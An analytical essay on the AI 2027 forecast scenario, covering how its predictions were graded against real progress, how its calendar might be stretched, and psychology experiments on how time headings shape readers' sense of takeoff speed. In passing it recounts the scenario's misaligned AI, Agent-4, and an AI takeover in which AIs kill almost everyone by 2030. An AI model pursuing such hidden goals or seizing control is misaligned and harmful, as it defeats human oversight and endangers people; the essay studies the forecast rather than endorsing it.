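- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas AI companies in the story reach that value in June.
- The length of coding tasks that AIs can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

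The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine the results. Across all 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace and which the team considers less informative than direct measures of what AIs can do.

Later estimates put reality closer to the scenario. A note added to the grading in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. They had dropped some older predictions by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

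Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The forecasts that were too optimistic came mostly from the leaders of AI companies, and what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

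### Stretching the calendar

The simplest way to use a pace score is to divide the scenario's whole predicted timeline by it. The scenario puts 32 months between its publication in April 2025 and the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65), and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029.

| Pace | Source of the estimate | "June 2027" moves to | "December 2027" moves to |
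|---:|---|---|---|
| 65% | February 2026 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 75% | July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| 70% | August 2026, low end | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 90% | August 2026, high end | September 2027 | April 2028 |

The estimated date for the events of "June 2027" moved five months between February and July, and the August range spans eight months. So even if the story were exactly right apart from its speed, the pace scores would be too rough to place those events in a particular month.

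Stretching the calendar can also help separate late predictions from wrong ones. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and directs most new chips to a single zone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this chapter more of a miss, since its forecasters would probably have heard by August if it had happened. But at 75% of the predicted pace, the chapter would run from about September 2026 to February 2027, so it wasn't due by August. It may turn out to be late rather than wrong, though a political decision in Beijing needn't follow the pace of AI research.

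In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. Stretching the story's calendar would lengthen the predicted lead and make the error worse.

### Why an even stretch is crude

Stretching every month by the same factor would be correct if research ran at 65% of the predicted speed at every stage, with and without AI help. But the delay may come mostly from AI's contribution to research. In the February grading, that contribution was behind pace, largely because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In August, it was still much further behind than the other measures. Because it drives the 2027 chapters, this evidence suggests that a stretch that fitted the earlier chapters would have been too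 short for the later ones.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than they have been growing. Stretching the timeline uniformly to 65% speed has takeoff running from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in their forecasting model, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Until August 2026, the team's model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AIs with new algorithms during takeoff, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, worried about other such delays that nobody had thought of, so he gave a 25% chance that takeoff must last at least six months, however fast the rest of the research goes.

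Even a steady exponential trend makes dates very sensitive to its rate. The August update includes a simple forecast based on *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work with AI help. If *U* is the present uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at which AI fully automates coding, and the amount above 1 doubles every *D* months, then the time left in months is

T = D × log₂((U\* − 1) ÷ (U − 1)).

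Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would therefore take about 4.2 more doublings, or 21 months, ending in May 2028. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Each extra month in the doubling time delays the date by more than four months.

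Besides this calculation, Kokotajlo used forecasts based on revenue and on the length of tasks that AIs can complete, along with the stretched calendar of *AI 2027*. Their rough agreement gave him some confidence. His median for the full automation of coding was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Both men had helped write *AI 2027*, which assigns this sort of event to a single month.

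The stretched calendar could contribute to that forecast only because the original story had dates. The method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are following it, and adjust the rest. A scenario that said only "the late 2020s" would have given the graders almost nothing to measure. So a month in a heading can be useful for tracking progress even if nobody believes that exact month is right.

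### The cost of moving a date

Lifland and his co-authors could in principle have reissued the story with new headings after each new measurement. He told Filan that they could easily adjust the computing power figures after writing the scenario, because a somewhat different number seldom changes what happens. But moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 was "a lot of work", so they made few such changes.

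At 65% of the predicted pace, the committee vote on whether to keep using the suspect AI moves from October 2027 to February 2029, a few weeks after a presidential inauguration. The scenario would have to specify who had won, what the candidates had promised about AI, and whether a new administration would handle the crisis in the same way. The slowdown ending would need even more rewriting, because its plot builds towards the November 2028 election and superintelligence would now arrive after that election.

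The headings have not changed, but their authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. By February 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the length of takeoff, measured from the full automation of coding, was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about one, compared with nine months in the story. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, Lifland's median would move the end of takeoff from December 2027 to March 2029.

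Their dates for the start of takeoff came closer again over the following months. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from mid-2028 to November 2027. Rodriguez and Cox report that when he spoke to Rodriguez in late July, his median for the automation of all AI research was still the end of 2028. Lifland spoke to Filan some time before their interview came out in August, so his remarks there also predate the team's latest forecasts.

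### The estimates of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the team moved its forecasts sharply again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

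At 75% of the predicted pace, November 2026 corresponds to about June 2026 in the story. Measured by how much AI was speeding up research, it corresponds to about April 2027, ten months later in the story. Stretching the story's timeline evenly would have missed this difference.

All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher therefore matches the scenario's year again, but hardly its month. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of the AIs' research taste (their judgment about which experiments to run) gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend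 in employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, updated less and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen, so people should also prepare for 2027 to pass without such a researcher.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and he thinks the extra experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI help does. He also doubts the informal staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times faster. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic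 would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, comparing the best current AI with an older model, and their answers imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

He also objects to the time between milestones. METR measured how fast AI was improving AI research, which is evidence about when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive. That measurement doesn't show how long such a researcher would need to produce an AI that beats experts in every other field, where progress may have to wait for data nobody has collected yet. If he is right about that delay, the August 2027 heading in *AI 2027* could be nearly correct and the December heading several years too early.

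## Experiments on how people judge duration and growth

In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The number of headings in between might affect how long that period seems to a reader. Psychologists have studied similar effects in how people judge everyday tasks, waits and number series, including taxi rides and Christmas shopping. Applying their results to a scenario takes some guesswork, because these are very different from a story about AI.

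### Crossing a boundary

Kristin Donnelly, Giovanni Compiani and Ellen Evers compared periods of equal length that cross different numbers of calendar boundaries. According to Bocchi and Trupia's *How Long Will This Take?* (2023), the week from 31 March to 6 April feels longer to people than the week from 2 to 8 April. Donnelly and her colleagues propose that people treat hours, months and years as categories, and that two times seem closer together when they fall in the same category.

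Chicago Booth Review's *Why Some 30-Minute Appointments Seem Longer than Others* (2023) describes some of the seven experiments that tested whether a period seems longer when it crosses more boundaries, such as hours or months. In one, 576 people guessed how much work they could do in a given slot, and they expected to do more if the slot crossed more hour boundaries. In another, 600 people tended to put activities they wanted to savour into slots that crossed more of them. British participants, who write the day before the month, also rated date ranges as longer when they spanned more months, so the effect isn't only due to people looking at the leftmost digit. Data on more than 1.8 million rideshare trips were consistent with the experiments. Passengers were less likely to choose a cheap shared ride if it would arrive after the next hour began and a private ride would arrive before.

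The superhuman coder and superintelligence are in the same category under the single heading "2027" but nine categories apart under monthly headings. If the effect carries over, monthly headings should make takeoff feel longer, and therefore slower. Donnelly and her colleagues found the effect with discrete events and seasons as well as with units of time, so chapter breaks might produce it even in a story without dates.

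They also found that people pay most attention to the largest unit of time that differs between the start and end of a period. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the whole takeoff happens within one calendar year. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives four months later, in April 2028, so takeoff crosses a New Year. The slowdown takeoff should therefore seem more than four months longer, whichever headings the author uses.

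The researchers told Bocchi and Trupia that they doubt boundaries change how long a period feels while someone is living through it, unless something such as a ticking clock keeps drawing attention to the boundaries. They suspect boundaries do affect judgments made afterwards. A scenario's reader isn't living through 2027, and the headings draw attention to every boundary, so this limit may not matter much for scenarios.

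The effect did not appear in a test with a clock. In *Second Hand Effects*, Narwal, Goldstone and colleagues had 136 students watch a clock's second hand for four, seven or ten seconds and then hold down a key for the same length of time. The number of marks the hand crossed had no overall effect on how long they held the key. In a second experiment with 202 students, crossing more marks made people overestimate how far the hand had travelled but didn't significantly change their sense of the time. A few seconds on a clock face are very different from nine months in a story, but the results suggest that boundaries might make AI seem to have advanced further without making the period seem longer.

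### Months, years and elapsed time

A seven-year warranty and an 84-month warranty last equally long, but the difference between two warranties looks larger when their lengths are given in months. Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011), in *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger*, call this the unit effect. People seem to respond to the number and neglect the unit. In one of their tests, more people chose an apple over a chocolate bar when the labels gave energy in kilojoules instead of kilocalories, because the gap was 782 instead of 187. Reminding people that the choice of unit is arbitrary removed the effect.

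*Is bigger always better?* (Cadario, 2016) replicated the unit effect with carbon emissions figures in car advertisements. People who were good with numbers were, if anything, more prone to it. This is a little worrying for AI scenarios, whose readers are probably more numerate than average.

The unit effect is the tendency to judge a quantity as larger when it is expressed in smaller units, so a takeoff of "nine months" should seem longer than one of "three-quarters of a year". In three studies, Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), *The role of evaluation mode*, found that the effect appears when people compare options side by side and weakens when they see one option after another. Reading a single scenario from start to finish is closer to the second situation, so the unit probably matters more to someone comparing forecasts. For example, the gap between the story's nine-month takeoff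 and Lifland's later median of about two years can be written as about 15 months or about 1.25 years.

People can be more willing to wait for money when the options are given as dates than as lengths of time. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, asked students at the London School of Economics to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. One question offered £370 on 26 September 2003 or £450 on 25 June 2004. Other students saw the same times as 4 and 13 months away, or as 17 and 56 weeks away. The extra wait was nine months in every version, which is also the length of takeoff in *AI 2027*. When the times were given as dates, 60% of the students were willing to wait for the larger sum, compared with 29% for months and 14% for weeks.

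The researchers repeated the comparison in several ways. The table shows how often people chose the larger, later sum, averaged over four questions.

| Participants | Type of decision | Times given as dates | Times given as delays |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 86 | Imaginary choices | 59% | 27% in months, 19% in weeks |
| 160 | Filling in a missing sum or time | 48% | 24% |
| 59 | Choices with a chance of real payment | 65% | 22% |
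| 88 | Imaginary choices over longer periods | 40% | 19% |

In the last of these studies, students who saw both the date and the delay chose the larger sum only 21% of the time, almost the same rate as students who saw the delay alone.

People may be willing to wait without feeling that the wait is short. Seeing a date may make them think more about the money, or they may find the arithmetic harder and choose the larger sum. Read and colleagues considered these explanations and two others that apply more directly to scenarios. People may underestimate the time between two dates, or the dates may look alike. August 2003 and September 2004 seem closer on the page than 3 months and 16 months do.

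To see whether dates affect more than money decisions, researchers told a group of MIT students on 8 December that a 12-week-old baby weighed 13 pounds. Some students guessed his weight "when he is 36 weeks old" and others "on May 5". The average guesses were 29.3 pounds and 24.7 pounds, so the students who saw a date predicted 28% less growth. A real baby would weigh about 21 pounds.

This looks like the most relevant result for AI scenarios, since it is about how much change people expect by a date. However, the two questions don't cover the same period. The baby would be 36 weeks old on about 25 May, but the date given was 5 May, only 21 weeks after 8 December. Unless that date is a misprint, students given the date had to imagine almost three weeks less growth. At the growth rate the other group assumed, those weeks would account for about two-fifths of the difference between the guesses.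 The original difference was only just statistically significant, so what remains is weak evidence. The experiments with money don't have this problem.

Donnelly reported a similar pattern for shorter periods in *Does Your Brain Think Accurately About Time?* (Chicago Booth Review). Half an hour feels longer to people when it is described as "30 minutes" than when it is given as a start and end time.

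We can infer little from these results about monthly headings compared with yearly ones, because both are dates. The results do suggest that takeoff will seem shorter in a dated scenario than in a forecast that gives its length as nine months. The students who saw both the date and the delay chose almost as if they had seen only the delay, so an author who wanted to reduce this effect could print the elapsed time next to the date, for example "June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder".

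### Events along the way

An event can seem longer ago if a person can recall many later events connected to it. In *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far*, Zauberman, Levav and colleagues (2009) call these later events markers and found support for the effect in three studies. Unrelated events in the same interval did not make the original event seem longer ago. The effect also didn't depend on how memorable, emotional or important the original event was, or on when people thought it had happened.

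*Our brains are confused about time* (Edwards, 2010) describes research in which students estimated how long ago news events had happened, including Ben Bernanke's appointment as chairman of the Federal Reserve and Britney Spears shaving her head. The students underestimated the time by three months on average. The more they remembered about related developments since an event, the longer ago it seemed.

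On this account, takeoff should feel long in *AI 2027* because the chapters between March and December 2027 are full of related events. The effect comes from the events rather than the monthly headings. Removing only the headings would leave readers with just as many markers, but cutting most of the events should shrink the effect even if the headings stayed. Markers are therefore mainly a reason to expect compression to affect how long takeoff feels. The time step would matter only if it changed what the scenario included or what readers remembered.

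Laboratory studies of shorter periods have found the reverse. In *Mnemonic Content and Hippocampal Patterns Shape Judgments of Time*, which combined memory tests with brain scans of 147 healthy young adults, boundaries between events made people judge durations as shorter. The length of the period might explain the difference, since Zauberman's students were thinking about news from months or years earlier. The laboratory studies also differ in counting boundaries, where one event ends and another starts, rather than markers, which are things that happened during the period and that a person can still recall.

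A scenario fits neither case well. *AI 2027* takes about 40 minutes to read but covers years of events. It is also unclear what a reader would treat as one event. The discovery that OpenBrain's newest AI is misaligned, the leak and the committee vote take up two monthly chapters, but many readers may remember them as a single crisis. In *Unfolding event structure distorts subjective time*, Wen, Yousif and Sherman (2026) point out that researchers know less about how an event's beginning, middle and end affect its felt length than about the boundaries between events.

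### Listing the steps

People commonly expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. *Backward planning* describes this bias, known as the planning fallacy, across personal, academic and work tasks. In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans suggested that people make this mistake partly because they don't think through all the parts of a task. They asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for predicted a longer time than those who answered straight away.

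A month-by-month account of takeoff also breaks it into parts. A reader who thinks of takeoff as "AI improves itself until it is superintelligent" may imagine it happening overnight. After the same reader sees the training runs, security clearances and arguments about whether to stop, takeoff might seem longer.

Later work makes this less certain. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 Italian undergraduates how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning quick parts of the job, such as adding italics and bold, lowered the estimates. Students who were shown slow parts, such as inserting phonetic symbols, gave the highest estimates, although the reported tests don't show a clear difference between them and the students who saw no list.

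In another experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Students whose question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, an early step, gave longer estimates than students whose question mentioned putting on their chosen outfit at the end. The researchers think people imagine the steps after the one mentioned in more detail than the steps before it. In a third study, mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

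Other tests have also had mixed results. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list and found that this did not reduce the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) reported in a poster that breaking a task down raises time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Much of the uncertainty about takeoff comes from gaps in knowledge instead, such as not knowing how quickly good ideas for improving AI run out. If Carney is right, listing the stages of takeoff might not change readers' estimates much.

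The effect of a monthly scenario would then depend on which steps its author lists. Two months of security clearances should raise a reader's estimate, and a theft that takes less than two hours should lower it. These experiments measured people's own predictions, but a reader of *AI 2027* already knows how long takeoff lasts in the story, so listing steps would mainly affect how long the reader expects it to last in reality.

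### Guessing how a series continues

The experiment that most resembles a choice of time step appears in Wagenaar and Timmers's 1978 paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They showed 128 Dutch psychology students series of numbers that grew exponentially, and told them that the numbers were observations from the last three, five or seven years of a growing process, such as pollution or inflation. Each student saw three, five or seven numbers and had 20 seconds to guess the value after a further period as long as the one already covered.

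Showing students more numbers did not change the range a series covered. One series ran from 3 to 148, and its correct continuation was about 8,100. The typical guesses below come from equations the researchers fitted to the students' answers.

| Numbers shown | Typical guess | Correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3, 20, 148 | 780 | 8,100 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 440 | 8,100 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 320 | 8,100 |

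Every group guessed far too low, and the students with the most information did worst. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people estimate growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together. They had already seen the same pattern when they presented exponential growth without numbers.

Students who saw three numbers came closer to the correct answers, which were enormous, because they were more willing to give a large answer. Seeing fewer numbers didn't make them better at noticing how fast a series was growing. In the fitted equations, sensitivity to the growth rate was close to zero in all three groups.

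A monthly scenario also shows readers more points on the same curve. Suppose *AI 2027* stopped in September 2027, when the progress multiplier reaches 50, and readers had to guess the multiplier for the following summer. If they behaved like the Dutch students, readers who had seen a figure for every month would guess lower than readers who had seen only three figures. Both groups would probably guess too low, especially since the multiplier grows faster than exponentially, taking five months to go from 3 to 10 and then only three to go from 10 to 50.

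Readers have to extrapolate only beyond the point where a scenario stops. *AI 2027* describes what follows September 2027, while readers of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay have to imagine that year for themselves. A story with short steps that stops just before the steepest growth could lead readers to expect too little growth afterwards.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people underestimate growth much less when they see it as a decreasing series. Even then, only about a quarter of the participants performed as well as the mathematics requires with numerical series. *AI 2027* already gives some of its figures in this form. In June, OpenBrain takes about a month to make a year of algorithmic progress, and in September it takes a week. A reader may find it easier to continue that series than one that goes from 10 to 50.

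### Longer and faster at once

The results on boundaries, markers and lists mostly suggest that a takeoff told in months will seem longer. A longer takeoff is by definition a slower one, but readers may not judge speed that way. They may judge it by how much changes in a given time, roughly

felt speed = felt change ÷ felt duration.

Monthly chapters could make takeoff seem longer and the total change seem greater. If takeoff seemed 20% longer and the change 50% greater, takeoff would seem 25% faster (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

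In the first experiment by Narwal and colleagues, which used a clock, students held down a key for about a tenth of a second longer when the second hand moved four times faster. More movement in the same time made the time seem longer, even though the hand was visibly moving faster.

Close dates might also make a large change more striking. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier doubles between the August and September headings, and a reader can hardly miss that this took one month. If a single chapter covered all of 2027, the same reader might notice only that AI research became much faster that year. This would make the monthly version seem faster. But in the experiment with number series, closer points made people expect less growth, which suggests the opposite. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the reader is thinking about what just happened or what comes next.

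Readers also get information from headings, and this could matter more than any bias. Someone who has read one chapter called "2027" may remember that takeoff lasted about a year, while someone who has read monthly chapters is more likely to remember that it ran from March to December. The yearly heading would then make takeoff seem a third longer than it was, the opposite of what the research on boundaries would predict.

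### A test using the same story

An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same scenario under different headings. The scenario might follow AI from January to December 2027 in about 3,000 words. One group would read it under twelve monthly headings, another under the single heading "2027", and a third under monthly headings that also give the elapsed time, such as "June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder". The text under the headings would be identical in all three versions and would name the month of each important event, so every reader would have the same information about dates.

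To test the effect of the stopping point, half of each group would read a version that ends in August, with the superhuman AI researcher. The other half would read on to superintelligence in December. The shorter version would need extra material about 2026, because otherwise any difference in answers could come from reading time.

The order of the questions matters, because counting the months might change how long they feel. Participants would first mark on a line how long March to August had felt, since both versions cover that period. They would then rate how fast AI had improved over those months, and only after that say how many months had passed. Next, they would predict how long it would take in reality to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Finally, they would guess the progress multiplier six months after the last one they had read, which would test whether the result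 with Dutch students holds for a story.

Any effect of headings is likely to be small. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two sets of headings requires about 400 people per set, or 1,200 for three sets. Testing whether the headings matter more in one ending than in the other would take about four times as many people. The researchers should also use at least one other story, perhaps about an epidemic, in case the result is peculiar to the AI plot. They would need to analyze responses from people who have already read *AI 2027* separately, because those people know how the story continues.

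If readers of the monthly version rated the period as longer and the improvement as slower, the research on boundaries would apply well to scenarios. If they rated the period as longer but the improvement as faster, short steps would be increasing perceived change more than perceived time. If the groups differed only in how many months they remembered, the headings would be serving mainly as labels, and an author could get the same result by putting the dates in the text.

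## How step size and stopping point change the takeoff a reader sees

Rewriting a scenario under different headings shows some of these effects without an experiment. The three versions below retell how AI improves in the race ending of *AI 2027*. They keep the same events and dates and change only how the calendar is divided.

### One entry per year

- 2025: AI agents go on sale. They are expensive and often bungle their tasks.
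- 2026: With AI help, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it otherwise would.
- 2027: OpenBrain automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and ends the year with superintelligence.
- 2028: The AIs design robots, which build factories, which build more robots.

AI seems to improve gradually for two years and then suddenly, because the whole progression from superhuman coder to superintelligence falls inside the 2027 entry. A reader can tell that takeoff lasted less than a year, but not whether it took a few days or eleven months.

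The yearly version leaves out the stages in between, which are the story's best evidence that automating coding doesn't lead to superintelligence overnight. In the full story, the superhuman coders speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold at first, and the best human researchers are still useful in June. In the yearly version, people go from having AI assistants to being obsolete in one step.

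The AI Futures Project published a summary of the scenario in yearly entries for 2025, 2026 and 2027. The 2027 entry starts with automated coding and ends at the decision to race or slow down, so superintelligence arrives in an undated ending, though a list of takeaways further down places it by the end of 2027. The summary also describes the automation of coding before China's theft of OpenBrain's AI, but in the full story the theft happens a month before the automation. This kind of reversal is easy to miss when the entries are yearly.

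### The published steps

- Early 2026: AI help speeds up algorithmic progress 1.5 times.
- January 2027: A new AI triples the pace, and each researcher becomes the manager of an AI team.
- March 2027: OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, and the multiplier is 4.
- June 2027: The multiplier is 10, and most of the staff can no longer contribute.
- September 2027: Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The multiplier is 50.
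- December 2027: OpenBrain has superintelligence.

Takeoff now looks like a process in which people lose their usefulness over several months. The start of 2027, when the headings become monthly, is the part that looks sudden. One reader complained on Twitter that 2026 had "large gaps of inactivity" before events picked up again in 2027. To this reader, it looked as if the authors were justifying a year they had already chosen.

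Max Harms, who had reviewed the scenario in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), replied that more should happen each year if progress is accelerating. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) He guessed that Kokotajlo had also worked out 2025 and 2026 month by month, then merged those months because less changed in them. If so, the reader mistook compression for a forecast that nothing would happen.

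The monthly version also hides much of the acceleration from anyone who reads at a steady speed. The multiplier takes a year to double from 1.5 to 3, then doubles about every two months until September. But each doubling takes up about 900 words in both periods, excluding the boxes, so AI's contribution to research grows at a nearly constant rate per page.

### Steps of equal research progress

If each entry contained six months of ordinary algorithmic progress, some of them would read like this:

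- January to April 2026: Coding assistants speed up algorithmic progress 1.5 times.
- January and February 2027: A new AI triples the pace.
- Six weeks from early March 2027: A superhuman coder starts work.
- Eighteen days in June 2027: Most human researchers have little left to add.
- Seven days in August 2027: AI can do the whole of a top researcher's job.
- Two hours in December 2027: AI gets slightly closer to beating people at everything.

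By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, human researchers alone would need 118 years to do the work of takeoff, which makes 236 entries if each covers six months of that work. Research looks perfectly gradual at this step size, and a reader who skipped the dates could think takeoff was slow. Only the dates show the speedup, because an entry spans four months of calendar time at the start and two hours at the end. About 190 of the entries come after the superintelligent AI researcher arrives in November.

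The human side of the story mostly disappears, because clearances and meetings take much longer than the period an entry covers. This version suits a history of AI research, but it would make the government look inactive.

### Three places to stop

Cutting the published version short also changes how fast takeoff looks, even though the remaining chapters stay the same.

| Last event narrated | Latest multiplier in the main text | Takeoff speed a reader could infer |
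|---|---:|---|
| End of 2026 | 1.5 | None, or about 80 years if AI help never increased |
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 50 | About one year if the multiplier kept growing, nearly three if it stayed at 50 |
| AI takeover, 2030 | 50 | Nine months to superintelligence, over three years to the takeover |

If a reader stops at the end of 2026, takeoff hasn't begun. The figure of 80 years comes from dividing 118 years of research by 1.5, which assumes that AI help never increases. That is an odd assumption, but the chapters up to that point don't give a better number. Readers who open the box at the end of 2026 do get one, because it places the whole passage to superintelligence in 2027.

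By the October vote, the reader has seen the multiplier rise from 4 in March to 50 in September. OpenBrain would finish the remaining research around the end of February 2028 if the multiplier kept growing by the same percentage each month, or in late 2029 if it stayed at 50. Both projections are slower than the nine months in the full story, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to grow even faster after September. Even an attentive reader would therefore expect a slower takeoff than the one in the full story, unless they had opened September's box, which lists the date of every milestone.

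Readers who continue to 2030 learn how the scenario ends, but the takeoff could also seem slower to them. The AIs wait until the middle of that year to kill almost everyone, 39 months after the superhuman coder appears. A reader who measures takeoff by how long AI takes to overturn ordinary life might remember it as lasting three years instead of nine months.

### What the 2021 essay left out

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a real example of the earliest stopping point. It ends with no economic growth from AI, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he expected a slow takeoff.

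Kokotajlo expected the opposite, as he explained in a comment under Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022). Hobbhahn's scenario, partly inspired by Kokotajlo's essay, takes ten to twenty years to reach superintelligence after AI has automated most AI research, and Kokotajlo asked why. He agreed that early AI systems would take a long time to transform the economy, and said this was why GDP doesn't accelerate by 2026 in his own story.

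He expected a very different pace after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do every relevant intellectual task human professionals can, only cheaper and faster. He thought the software would then improve dramatically on much the same hardware in "less than a year probably", and possibly in weeks or days. Fully automated industry might then take a few years at most. Hobbhahn doubted this because he thought an AI trying to improve itself would still need more computing power, new training data and new tasks to train on.

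Hobbhahn's post is dated 15 December 2022, so the exchange came at least 16 months after the essay and can't show what Kokotajlo believed when he wrote it. But Kokotajlo also left a comment under the essay, shortly after ChatGPT came out, about what he originally had in mind. In 2021 his median date for AGI was around 2029, but the story developed faster than that, and AI took over in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He expected a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He stopped because he found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to post the rest first. This explanation is more specific than his later remark that he had "chickened out".

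The essay therefore stopped before the fast part of the forecast, which was due to begin within a year of the last chapter. Kokotajlo thought many readers who expected AGI to be more than twenty years away had found the essay about right without noticing where it was heading. This is only his impression, but one reply supports it. A commenter who expected AGI in the mid-2030s, and its largest effects in the 2050s or 2060s, objected that the escalation was too fast. The commenter and Kokotajlo were soon arguing about how quickly machines could take apart Mercury. None of this was in the essay, so someone could have agreed with all five chapters and still disagreed with Kokotajlo by decades about when later events would happen.

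He didn't think he had hidden it completely, and he challenged readers to name any ability needed to speed up AI research, or to take over, that the AIs in his 2026 chapter didn't already have in weak form.

### Reactions to the date and to the speed

*AI 2027* includes the takeoff that the essay left out, but much of the discussion was about the year. Lifland told Filan that people focused on when AGI would arrive more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. He was partly pleased, because many readers began to take an early arrival more seriously. But some fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median.

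The publicity emphasized both the year and the monthly steps. Patel titled his launch interview "2027 Intelligence Explosion: Month-by-Month Model". But Alexander hedged the date from the start in the subtitle of *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Harms thought the story was unrealistically smooth, because a war, a terrorist attack or a new law could easily delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. His median date for losing control of AI was around 2030 or 2031, and he predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

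He then went through the story month by month, comparing it with the timeline he considered most likely.

| Development | In the scenario | In Harms's most likely timeline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain uses its superhuman coder, Agent-3 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| AIs amount to a "country of geniuses" | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| Agent-4 is ready | September 2027 | End of 2027 or early 2028 |

Harms places each event two to four months later than the scenario does, but the gap between Agent-3 and Agent-4 hardly changes, going from six months to six or seven. He therefore objects almost entirely to the dates and accepts something close to the scenario's takeoff speed. He regarded even the difference in dates as a quibble, since his most likely year for losing control was 2028 instead of late 2027. *LessDoom*, a response posted the day after the scenario came out, also broadly accepted the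 dates and the takeoff speed, calling it very plausible that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of years and superhuman AI shortly afterwards.

Reactions to the speed are harder to find. One commenter under Harms's post asked why the powerful AIs of 2027 improve themselves but produce no breakthroughs in other fields, such as raising human intelligence. Another replied that nearly everything important happens within one year, so AI research can get far ahead before the rest of society changes much. The question is natural after reading monthly chapters, because so much text about a few months can make them feel long enough for other inventions.

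Kokotajlo told Collier that people often talk past each other about "fast versus slow takeoff" and could clear up some of the confusion by comparing concrete stories. In the exchange with Harms, for example, only the monthly dates made it possible to see that the two men disagreed about when takeoff would start but hardly at all about how long it would last.

### Ways to correct a false impression

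The scenario's website has a panel of forecasts beside the text that updates as the reader moves through the story, not at regular calendar intervals. A multiplier that doubles every 900 words will seem to grow steadily there, even if its doubling time falls from a year to two months. A count of the months since the superhuman coder arrived would show the speed of takeoff more clearly.

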